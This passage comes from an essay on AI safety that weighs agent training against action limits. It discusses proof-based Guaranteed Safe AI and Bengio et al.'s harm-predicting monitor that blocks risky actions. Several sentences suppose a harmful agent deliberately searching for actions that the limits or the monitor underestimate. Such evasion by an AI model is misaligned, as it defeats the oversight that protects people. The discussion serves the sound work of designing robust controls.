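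One reason to combine training with limits on an agent's actions is that harm then occurs only when both fail. Suppose a trained agent still attempts something harmful in one task in a hundred, and the limits fail to stop one attempt in a hundred. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one task in 10,000. With either safeguard alone, it could occur in one in a hundred. Independence is doubtful, however, because an agent pursuing a harmful outcome will look for attempts that the limits fail to stop. The limits therefore need to withstand deliberate search, and the agent's actions need to be modelled carefully even if it is well trained.

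Those who favour strict limits can reply that goals are harder to verify than actions. A developer can check whether a computer has a network connection, but has no comparable test of which goals a model will pursue in a new situation. This is a good reason to remove every ability the agent doesn't need, but it doesn't help with the abilities the agent must keep.

### World models with proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a broader framework that relies more on proofs. Its three components are a *world model* that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

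Each component has a counterpart in the theory of social laws, namely the game model, the objective and the model checker. But the two approaches can prove different things. A strategic prohibition covers every strategy open to the agents, so nobody needs to know which one they will follow. A verifier can instead examine one system or one proposed plan. It may approve an agent that has dangerous abilities if it can prove that the agent's plan does not misuse them. This answers the objection that useful abilities are often dangerous, because the agent can keep such abilities but must justify each use. To bind an agent whose goals are unknown, the gate that rejects unproved plans must itself be regimented.

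The main difficulty then becomes building the world model. A warehouse robot's model needs to cover floors, shelves, motors and passing people, which engineers can describe with known margins of error. An agent that writes to strangers would need a model of how people react to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a proof to show that harm is sufficiently unlikely instead of impossible, but such a proof is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

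*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests obtaining those probabilities from another AI system, trained to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Before an agent acts, this system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This method doesn't require anyone to write down the agent's surroundings as a table of states and actions. But the developer has to trust the system's estimates, including those for actions unlike any in its training data, and an agent pursuing a harmful outcome has a reason to search for actions whose danger the system underestimates.
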